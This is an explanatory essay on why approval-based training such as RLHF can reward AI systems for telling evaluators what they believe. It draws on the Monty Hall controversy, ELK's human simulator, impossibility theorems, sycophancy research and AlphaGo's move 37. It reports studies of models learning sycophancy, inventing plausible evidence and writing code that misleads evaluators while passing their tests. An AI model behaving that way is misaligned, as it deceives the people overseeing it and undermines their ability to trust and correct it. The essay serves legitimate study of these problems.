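# Why honest AI systems must also persuade overseers of counterintuitive truths

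## Evaluators, prior beliefs and what it takes to change a mind

Developers train AI language models partly by having an evaluator, either a person or another AI model, judge their answers. The judgment determines how much reward the model being trained receives. This works when the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. When the evaluator is mistaken, a model with the correct answer earns the reward only if it also changes the evaluator's mind. A model that stands to gain from a falsehood must also persuade the evaluator. Safety researchers want to train models not to manipulate people, but honest correction and manipulation can look much alike from outside, because in both cases someone hears a machine's argument and changes their belief.

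### How a judgment becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes two or more answers to the same question, and an evaluator marks the better one. From many such comparisons developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns every answer a number. In the usual formulation the numbers for answers A and B, r(A) and r(B), satisfy

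P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means the evaluator would pick A about 88% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model over many rounds so that it writes answers with high numbers. In a variant called Constitutional AI, another AI model gives feedback by applying written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes this as a partial substitute for continuous human judgment.

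The formula has no term for truth. The reward model learns which answers evaluators prefer, and evaluators prefer true answers only to the extent that they recognize them. The result is an approval reward, which depends on whether the evaluator accepts the answer, not directly on whether the answer is true. Developers can reward correctness itself when a mathematics problem has a known solution or a program has to pass a set of tests, but much of what people ask of AI systems has no answer key. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, rewarding each step of the reasoning works well in mathematics, where a step has a verifiable answer, but open-ended work often offers nothing comparable.

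### Evaluators who know less than the system they judge

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* observes that human supervision comes under strain when an agent completes tasks faster than anyone can check them, or works on subjects that the person checking does not know well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a work on legal responsibility for AI agents, reports a finding by Zhu and colleagues that oversight scales worst for tasks that are easy to perform and hard to verify. For example, a system can write a plausible analysis of a drug trial in minutes, and a specialist may need days to find the flaw in it. As systems improve, more of their work will probably be like this. The evaluator's verdict then depends less on checking and more on what the evaluator already believed and how well the system argues.

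Scalable oversight research tries to keep supervision reliable under these conditions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 framed the problem as how to make good use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022 Bowman and colleagues were defining it as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. This change matters because giving an evaluator more time does not help much if they would reach the wrong verdict anyway.

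Researchers have proposed several remedies. In recursive reward modeling, AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Process supervision rewards sound intermediate steps as well as right conclusions. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks too broad for any single expert. It collects "complementary labels", which rule out an answer without identifying the right one, and shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from them.

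Debate bears most directly on persuasion. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge decides which case is more compelling without having to solve the problem alone. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes a theorem in favor of debate, which shows that if both debaters play optimally, a judge with modest computing power (polynomial time) can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe contains far harder problems than such a judge could solve unaided. But a debater wins by persuading the judge, so the method relies on the true side having the better arguments available and on the judge being able to follow them.

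The practical evidence for these protocols is thinner than the theory. In 2024 experiments described in *The Oversight Game*, weaker language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, but failed when the gap in capability grew too large. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that debate, and giving overseers more computing power, might not scale to superhuman systems. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production. It would therefore be unwise to assume that evaluators will recognize a correct answer just because they have a protocol to help them.

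### Truth, honesty, persuasion and manipulation

A claim is true if it fits the facts, regardless of who believes it. An honest speaker says what he or she believes, which may be false. For an AI system, "belief" is shorthand for whatever internal estimate guides its predictions and actions. Persuasion is any communication that aims to change what someone believes or does, and it may be legitimate or manipulative. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing the target's reasoning, although other definitions draw the line elsewhere. These distinctions are separate, so a person can argue fairly for a falsehood or bully someone into believing the truth.

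### The arithmetic of changing a mind

An evaluator rarely meets an answer without some opinion of it. The probability that the evaluator gives a claim before hearing the AI's case is the evaluator's prior. Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move it, and the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

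The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and should not change an evaluator's belief in the claim.

If an evaluator gives a claim a 5% probability, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. To bring the evaluator to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, the system must supply evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19. Reaching 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, takes a ratio of 9 × 19 = 171. The same calculation for other priors gives the following.

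| Prior | Prior odds | Ratio needed to reach 50% | Ratio needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 4 | 36 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 19 | 171 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 | 891 |

Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true. If each piece is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, an evaluator who starts out 50% confident in the claim needs four pieces to pass 90%, and one who starts at 5% needs eight.

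A surprising truth is a correct answer that the evaluator initially considers unlikely. It needs a much stronger case than a correct answer the evaluator already expected, and the evaluator is right to ask for one, because otherwise they would accept many false claims. Suppose an evaluator hears 1,000 claims and gives each a 5% probability of being true. The evaluator is well calibrated, so 50 are true and 950 are false. Suppose also that the arguments convince the evaluator of 95% of the true claims and only 5% of the false ones. Even with this likelihood ratio of 19, the evaluator accepts about 48 true claims and about 48 false ones. If half of the claims had been true, the same arguments would have led the evaluator to accept 475 true claims and 25 false ones.

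The calculation takes the prior as given, but people can be confidently wrong about a whole class of questions. One well-documented example is a puzzle about a television game show.

### The Monty Hall problem

In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in her column for the American magazine *Parade*. A contestant faces three closed doors, with a car behind one and goats behind the others. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to show a goat and offers a switch to door 2. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch, because door 1 has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car and door 2 has a 2/3 chance. Most people feel sure that the odds are even because two doors are still closed.

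Vos Savant was right, provided that the host always opens a losing door from the two the contestant did not pick, always offers the switch, and chooses at random when both of those doors hide goats. Suppose the contestant picks door 1. Before the host acts, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, so the odds are 1 to 1. The host opens door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind door 2, and with probability 1/2 if it is behind door 1. The likelihood ratio in favor of door 2 is therefore 1 divided by 1/2, or 2, and the odds become 2 to 1. Lo Bello (1991), in *Ask Marilyn*, gave an equivalent calculation for the mathematicians who had objected, and identified their mistake. They had treated the evidence as only the fact that door 3 hides a goat, which is equally compatible with the car being behind door 1 or door 2. The contestant also sees that a host who avoids the car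 opened door 3, which he is more likely to do if the car is behind door 2.

*Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) reports vos Savant's estimate that she received 10,000 letters, the great majority of them against her. People with Ph.D.s signed nearly 1,000 of the critical letters. By her own tally, reproduced in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host* (Weiner, 1995), 92% of letters from the general public and 65% of letters from universities disagreed with her. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor at George Mason University, asked her to confess her error and be more careful in future. He later wrote again to apologize, though Tierney found that few of the other critics who changed their minds did so.

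She kept trying new arguments, which Posner (1991) describes in *Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy*. She imagined a million doors, with the host opening all but the contestant's pick and one other. She compared the problem to the shell game, listed every possible outcome in a table, and described a visitor from a UFO who arrives late and really does face even odds. Finally, she asked mathematics teachers to play the game 400 times with their classes, staying 200 times and switching 200 times.

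Was it reasonable to demand that much evidence? Tierney played 20 games at the home of Monty Hall, the host of the original show. He won 4 of the 10 in which he stayed and 8 of the 10 in which he switched. Those results are about five times as likely if vos Savant was right as if both strategies win half the time. A skeptic who had given her answer a 5% chance of being right should therefore have moved to about 21%. On average, it would take roughly 50 games to bring that skeptic to 50% and roughly 90 to reach 90%. Four hundred games would leave no reasonable doubt.

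Paul Erdős, one of the most celebrated mathematicians of the twentieth century, needed a simulation too. Vazsonyi (1999) recounts in *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist* that he told Erdős the puzzle and its answer during a visit in 1995. Erdős replied, "No, that is impossible, it should make no difference." Vazsonyi showed him a decision tree, a diagram that works through the possible cases, but Erdős was not convinced. An hour later he came back, irritated, to ask why one should switch, and Vazsonyi admitted that he had no common-sense explanation. Vazsonyi then simulated the game on his computer, first showing games on the screen and then running 100,000 of them without pictures. Switching won about two thirds of the time. Erdős was "reluctantly convinced" but complained that he still did not see the reason. Some days later he phoned to say that Ron Graham, a mathematician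 at AT&T, had explained it to him.

This is one man's recollection, published three or four years after the visit, but psychologists have found the same gap between accepting the answer and understanding it. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviews 26 articles on the puzzle. In studies across several cultures, between 79% and 87% of people keep their first door. Playing repeatedly makes most groups switch more often, but even then few participants can state the correct probabilities. Doubters can check a simulation for themselves, and it can convince them of a true conclusion while they still don't understand why it is true. The decision tree was a sound argument, but it did not convince a listener who was a far better mathematician than the man presenting it.

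Vos Savant's wording of the puzzle did not say that the host must always offer a switch. If he offers one only to contestants who have already picked the car, switching always loses. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard statistician, told Tierney that, strictly, nobody could answer the question without knowing the host's motivation. Vos Savant accepted the point but noted that her angry correspondents had not raised it. An evaluator listening to an AI system is in a similar position. How much a good argument ought to count depends on how often the system would produce an equally good one for a false claim, and a sufficiently skilled arguer might manage that nearly every time.

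After the 20 games, Hall reread the column, noticed the gap in the rules and suggested some more trials. Tierney picked door 1, and Hall showed him a goat behind door 3, then offered him cash not to switch, raising the offer from $3,000 to $5,000. Tierney switched and got a goat. Hall explained that the rising offers were meant to make him surer of door 2. Hall had now given Tierney two reasons to switch, a run of fair games that supported a true belief and a series of cash offers that led him to a false one. Training that rewards or penalizes a system simply for changing minds would treat both kinds of persuasion the same way. Can training discourage manipulation without discouraging the answers evaluators most need to hear?

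## Why training on approval punishes correct answers the evaluator disbelieves

Training on approval discourages correct answers that the evaluator disbelieves, even when nobody has added a rule against manipulation. Suppose an evaluator marks 100 answers, and the system earns a point for each one the evaluator accepts. Without help, the evaluator would get 90 of the questions right and 10 wrong. The system can answer all 100 correctly. An honest reporter, which gives the answer it believes is true whatever the evaluator thinks, earns the 90 points where they agree. On the other 10 questions, it earns a point only if it changes the evaluator's mind. If it persuades the evaluator on 4 of them, it scores 94.

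A human simulator gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge to be true, even on the 10 questions the evaluator gets wrong, so it scores 100. Training therefore favors it over a system that answers every question correctly.

| Strategy | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter that convinces the evaluator on 4 of the 10 | 100 | 94 |
| Honest reporter that convinces the evaluator on all 10 | 100 | 100 |
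| System that is honest only when it expects to be believed | 94 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 90 | 100 |

More generally, if the evaluator is wrong about a share e of the questions, and the honest reporter changes the evaluator's mind on a share q of those, the reporter loses e × (1 − q) of the available reward. Here that is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6%. Better arguments reduce the loss, but the honest reporter can never get more reward than the human simulator, which already gets full marks. It can only match the simulator, and only if it persuades the evaluator every time.

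This happens in real training only under certain conditions. The reward must follow the evaluator's verdict, as it does in RLHF, and the evaluator must make mistakes that the system can predict. If an evaluator misreads one answer in ten at random, no system can predict which one, and the truth is still the best guess at the verdict. But a system can easily predict the verdict of an evaluator who always believes that the odds in the Monty Hall problem are even. The system must also predict verdicts accurately enough, since a simulator that got only 93 of the 100 right would lose to the honest reporter by a point. Honest arguments must sometimes fail to persuade the evaluator, which is likely when the evaluator's prior is very low. Finally, training must be thorough enough to find the behavior that earns the most reward. Penalizing persuasion would make the problem worse, because the honest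 reporter would lose points even on the four questions where it persuades the evaluator.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) introduced the human simulator in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for training methods that would work even in the worst case. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good to them. Some plans might put a fake diamond on the pedestal, or tamper with the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there.

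To forecast the video from a camera that someone has tampered with, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Developers want to use this knowledge, so they add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on scenarios simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in scenarios people cannot follow.

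Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator honestly translates the predictor's picture of events into human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The human simulator ignores most of what the predictor has worked out and reports what a person would conclude from the predicted video and the list of actions. If the camera shows a diamond and the trick is too subtle for a person to notice, the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

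When people label every training scenario correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get perfect scores, so the data don't favor either one. A single labeling mistake favors the human simulator, because it copies the mistake while the direct translator loses points for its correct answer. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and looked for ways to make training favor the direct translator.

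"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then label what happened. A reporter that copied the onlookers would do badly. But the operator can only use tricks that people can think of, so a reporter could do just as well by simulating a very thorough person who checks for all of them. It would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the operator more science, but training may discover facts about the world with less computation than any process that also explains them to people. A third proposal is to search directly for the model of the world that would let people make the best predictions. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, and then nobody could use it to find the diamond.

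The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. ARC rejects a method once someone describes a coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, so these counterexamples don't show how often real training would produce a human simulator.

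### Two impossibility theorems

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the argument mathematically using causal influence diagrams, which show a situation as variables with arrows from causes to effects. In one example, an AI says whether a piece of code is correct. The diagram contains the truth about the code, the AI's answer, the evaluator's verdict and the reward. Arrows run from the answer and the verdict to the reward, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. When the evaluator can see whether the code works, an arrow also runs from the truth to the verdict. When the bug is too subtle to see, the evaluator has to infer the truth from whatever else they can observe. No arrow runs directly from the truth to the reward, because developers cannot base a reward on something they do not observe.

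They define an honest answer as the one the AI considers most probable given what it has observed. They call an AI robustly capable if it chooses the behavior with the highest expected reward under every change in circumstances. They call the human simulator the "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator need not be human.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes even one learnable mistake in the training environment, every robustly capable AI is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, from what the AI can observe, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the AI sees a program with a rare overflow bug. It is 99% sure the program is incorrect, but 95% sure the evaluator will call it correct. Its expected reward is 0.05 for answering "incorrect" and 0.95 for answering "correct". A robustly capable AI therefore answers "correct", even though it believes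 the program is incorrect.

The proof first compares expected rewards, then shows that the AI knows better than the evaluator. The second step matters because an AI that shared the evaluator's error would honestly give the wrong answer. For this step, Friedl and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to do well under enough different circumstances must have an accurate causal model of its environment. The theorem requires a single decision, a single reward, and a best behavior that depends on the circumstances, and it covers "almost all" environments instead of all of them. The proof also uses a lemma that applies only when the AI's observations are enough to settle the question.

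Another condition, more important for persuasion, is that the decision must be "unmediated", which means that the AI's answer can affect the reward only directly, not by changing something else that affects the reward. The evaluator therefore reaches a verdict without being influenced by the AI's answer, and the reward depends on whether the two agree. Under this condition, the honest reporter from the earlier example could never change the evaluator's mind and would score 90.

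Real evaluators read the answer before they judge it. This weakens the theorem, because an honest reporter with a good enough argument can also earn the reward. But as with the 100 questions, honesty still earns less than the full reward unless every argument works. Letting the AI influence the verdict also creates a new risk, that it will earn reward by persuading the evaluator of false answers they would not have reached alone. Friedl and colleagues do not extend their theorem to decisions that influence the environment, though they note that Ceriscioli and Mohan have done so for part of Richens and Everitt's result. Experiments would need to measure how often honest arguments persuade a mistaken evaluator.

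Theorem 5.2 covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. In training, rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator lead to exactly the same best behavior. The best behaviors differ only afterwards, when nobody is correcting the AI. A training method that does not favor any one of the AIs that do equally well may therefore produce the evaluation simulator. This theorem does not depend on Richens and Everitt's conditions, but its conclusion is weaker, because it shows only that the bad outcome is possible and not how probable it is.

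The assumption of indifference is open to challenge because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and reporting what is true might be simpler than modeling a particular person's blind spots. In support of this, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Burns and colleagues (2023) in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. The strong model kept other errors, however, and Harris and colleagues suggest that systematic errors with a simple pattern, such as a preference for agreement, are the most likely to persist.

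Friedl and colleagues offer no solution. They do show that a capable AI with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers works wherever someone can check them. They also consider scoring rules from forecasting, which can make reporting one's real probabilities the best strategy, but applying them requires knowing what actually happened, which the evaluator doesn't. The impossibility result covers only training that depends on the AI's behavior. It would not cover looking inside the AI and using what it appears to believe as feedback, which they list as a direction for future work.

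### Evaluators who prefer agreement

One mistake a model can learn from evaluators is their preference for being agreed with, which researchers have studied closely. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is wrong. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people who compared answers for training preferred false, sycophantic answers to correct ones a significant share of the time, as *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) recounts.

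Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite 2025 work that found sycophancy in frontier models, in medical conversations and in mathematical proofs. They also cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI traced a lapse in a model's behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. Earlier studies had reported that sycophancy often increases with preference training and model size. But most of this evidence was observational and did not show whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both were responsible.

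Shapira and colleagues set out to isolate the mechanism. They start with a base model that sometimes agrees with a user's false belief and sometimes corrects it. Training raises the probability of each answer in proportion to e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how hard the training pushes. If all the agreeing answers earn one reward and all the corrections earn another, this gives

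odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × reward gap)

Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing earns 1 point more than correcting it. Training with pressure β = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and β = 2 raises it to 76%. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, β = 2 would raise agreement to about 7%. The base model's firm knowledge therefore gives some protection against an evaluator's bias, and this protection is weakest where the model is unsure.

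Light training increases sycophancy if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than corrections. Heavier training can increase it even when corrections earn more on average, if a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps favoring agreement were common in their experiments and caused behavior to drift in every configuration they tried.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* goes further and argues that no amount of preference data could remove the problem, because a choice between two answers cannot record why the evaluator made it. The analysis by Shapira and colleagues supports the more limited claim that sycophancy grows where agreement earns more reward than correction, which depends on the prompt and on who supplied the preferences. They also derive a penalty on agreement that is just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above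 the base model's level. This penalty requires a prompt that reveals what the user thinks, but a human simulator can often guess the evaluator's opinion from the subject alone.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

A model can earn approval for a false answer by agreeing with the evaluator or by arguing well for the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on approval teaches a model to argue well for false answers. They used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. For QuALITY, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it, and a reward model scored the result. They tried one reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For APPS, they rewarded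 programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers had ten. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, rose in all three settings.

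| Task and reward | False positive rate before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% given in the abstract are in percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 60% in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the outputs from after training and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the increase. The trained model invented more plausible evidence, stopped contradicting itself in the middle of an argument, and wrote tangled programs that still passed the evaluators' tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and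 its remaining errors misled people far less often.

They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe was almost perfect at detecting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. Rewarding an AI for what it believes, instead of what it says, would require more reliable tools than this probe.

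Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that it cut the QuALITY passages to about a tenth of their average length before the model saw them. An AI checker estimated that this made 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could only score an argument on whether it sounded right. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

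Chandna and colleagues then repeated the QuALITY training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could handle them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near chance (50%) in the original setup. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had other aids that the reward models lacked.

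Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they corrected only one of the three settings. Their criticism doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the experiment is now weak evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people, at least on QuALITY, and even weaker evidence about honest reporters. A model that has not seen most of the passage usually can't work out the right answer, so training never made it choose between a correct answer it had found and one the evaluator would believe. In the corrected run, the model could find the right answer and the reward model could check it. The model became more accurate, which fits the theory well. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems optimized on user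 feedback.

### Describing the evaluator to the system

If developers know that their evaluators are unreliable, they could include that information in training. Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, in which each prompt carries a label describing whoever will judge the answer, including their weaknesses. After training, developers attach a label describing a much better evaluator than any they actually had. Training may still produce a model that simulates its evaluator, but the label is meant to let developers choose which evaluator it simulates, because simulating one who is never wrong would amount to telling the truth.

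In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to political questions written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each prompt named the viewpoint. They then asked the model to write for an unbiased evaluator, a label that had not appeared in training. An AI judge rated 64.8% of its paired answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, before any of this training, scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little under half of the damage. Because the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, Harris and colleagues treat the results only as an indication of direction.

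The second experiment comes closer to the problem of the disbelieving evaluator. A model, Qwen2.5 7B, had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and s points for endorsing one, where s stood for the evaluator's suggestibility and varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The label gave this suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was set to 0% in the final test.

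Without labels, 47.9% of the model's responses endorsed a wrong sum. About half of the sums were wrong, so the model was approving nearly everything. With correct labels, that share fell to 21.6%, and overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These figures are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Six runs learned to respond strongly to the label, and three remained sycophantic.

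The rewards in this experiment favored honesty more than an approval reward often does. Correcting the user earned a higher reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1, which was about half the time. Averaged over all levels of suggestibility, endorsing a wrong sum earned the same reward as rejecting it, so a model without labels had no reason to change. A model with labels could learn that honesty earned a higher reward at the lower levels and extrapolate slightly further down, to zero. If every evaluator in training had given a higher reward for agreement, the model would have had no such pattern to extrapolate.

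Harris and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that descriptions of evaluators will contain errors, which the model may learn. They answer that people can describe how they give feedback more easily than they can give feedback that reflects exactly what they want, and that a partial improvement would still be useful. The second is that the model may disregard a description of an evaluator who plainly does not exist, and answer for the people who really judge it. They expect the model to take the description seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

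Theorem 5.2 also suggests that a model asked to satisfy an ideal evaluator might report what people imagine such an evaluator would say, rather than what the model knows. These answers are the same on every question people can check, so labels for imperfect evaluators might not teach the model which one developers want. Neither experiment tested this, because neither included questions whose answers the model knew but its developers did not.

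## Go and chess moves that experts took for mistakes

Board games provide questions that a machine can answer but the best human judges cannot, which the experiments so far have mostly lacked. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game has far too many possible positions for anyone to check a move by working through every continuation, so players judge most moves by experience and by principles passed down from earlier generations.

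### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. In the second game, AlphaGo placed the 37th stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones. *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol*, a personal web page, explains why the move looked wrong. Players traditionally claim territory on the third and fourth lines, and a stone on the fifth seemed too far from the edge to secure territory and too close to be of much use elsewhere. The page quotes a live commentator who thought the move was a mistake, and Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, who said, "It's not a human move."

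AlphaGo's calculations support Fan's remark. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says AlphaGo estimated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move. About 325 points were still empty, so someone choosing at random would have been about 30 times as likely to pick it.

AlphaGo could estimate the chance of a human playing the move at one in ten thousand because it had first learned how people play from thousands of expert games, as Google DeepMind explains. It then learned from the results of games against versions of itself, and a separate network predicted who would win. The estimate therefore reflects how people play, not how good the move was. A program trained only to copy experts, or one rewarded according to commentators' first reactions, would almost never have played it. AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, so it did not have to persuade anyone.

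After AlphaGo won the game, the experts' tone changed. *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by the head of DeepMind, quotes the American commentator Michael Redmond, who admired the opening and called the whole "a beautiful, innovative game". Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, "But when I saw this move, I changed my mind." After the fourth game, the Korean professional Song Taegon said that players had begun to reconsider moves they once considered bad. AlphaGo had given no reasons for its moves, so the professionals could only study how the games continued and see who won.

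### What the win proved

The match was strong evidence about AlphaGo's skill but only weak evidence about move 37. Suppose a skeptic initially thought there was a 5% chance that AlphaGo was the stronger player, and suppose the stronger player wins 80% of games. AlphaGo's record of four wins and one loss is 64 times as likely if AlphaGo is stronger than if Lee is, so it should raise the skeptic's estimate from 5% to 77%.

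Now suppose the skeptic also gives move 37 a 5% probability of being excellent, and that AlphaGo would win 80% of the time after an excellent move and 70% after a poor one. The likelihood ratio of a win is then only 80/70, or about 1.14, so a win raises the probability that the move was excellent from 5% to 5.7%. The match is mainly indirect evidence for the move. It shows that AlphaGo is strong, and a strong player's odd moves are more likely to be good.

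Professionals who commented on the match did not take a win as proof that every move in it was good. Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's defeat in the second game on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time. In the fourth game, AlphaGo answered a brilliant move by Lee with a real mistake, move 79, and lost. In the fifth, Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but AlphaGo won. Even after that win, Hassabis wrote only that an early move in the game had looked like an error but might have been an effective new idea.

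An earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. According to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*, that version made mistakes, and stronger programs now rate some of its solid, conventional moves as inefficient. Judging a single move requires comparing it with the alternatives in the same position.

### How professionals changed their play

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, evaluated more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a free program that plays far above human level, to estimate the chance of winning after each professional's move and after the best move KataGo could find. A smaller gap between the two meant a better decision. The quality of professional play changed little for 66 years,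 then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared.

They also identified the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in their records. After 2016, this move came sooner. Before then, these novel moves had scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.09 points. Professionals before AlphaGo therefore had good reason to distrust an unfamiliar move from a human, but that distrust misled them when a much stronger player made one.

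Go programs don't explain their recommendations in words, but professionals seem to have learned something from them that they could apply in new positions, rather than just memorizing moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and the quality of these moves rose too. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, although by move 21 about 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

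This compares play before and after 2016, so other changes in those years may have contributed. It also counts a move as good if KataGo rates it highly, which favors players who have studied similar programs.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that part of the change began before AlphaGo. They measured how much parts of the board depend on one another. They used KataGo to estimate which player would end up controlling each point, then repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and contested areas shifted together. From these links they calculated a single number, called strategic tension. When it is high, one move can affect many areas at once.

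In professional games, tension was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It began to rise around 2008, when programs were improving but still could not beat top professionals. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled above its old level. General improvement does not explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that professionals learned from programs to leave more of the board unsettled. Their evidence is mostly timing, and AlphaGo cannot have caused the part of the rise that came before it.

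The new style is also harder for people to play. In evenly balanced positions, human error rates climb through the late middle of the game as unresolved fights accumulate, while programs' error rates stay low. Cerioli and colleagues also cite research that found that players converged on fewer patterns, and that openings changed fastest just after AlphaGo and then settled down. Some of the novelty of those years may have come from many players adopting the same new ideas.

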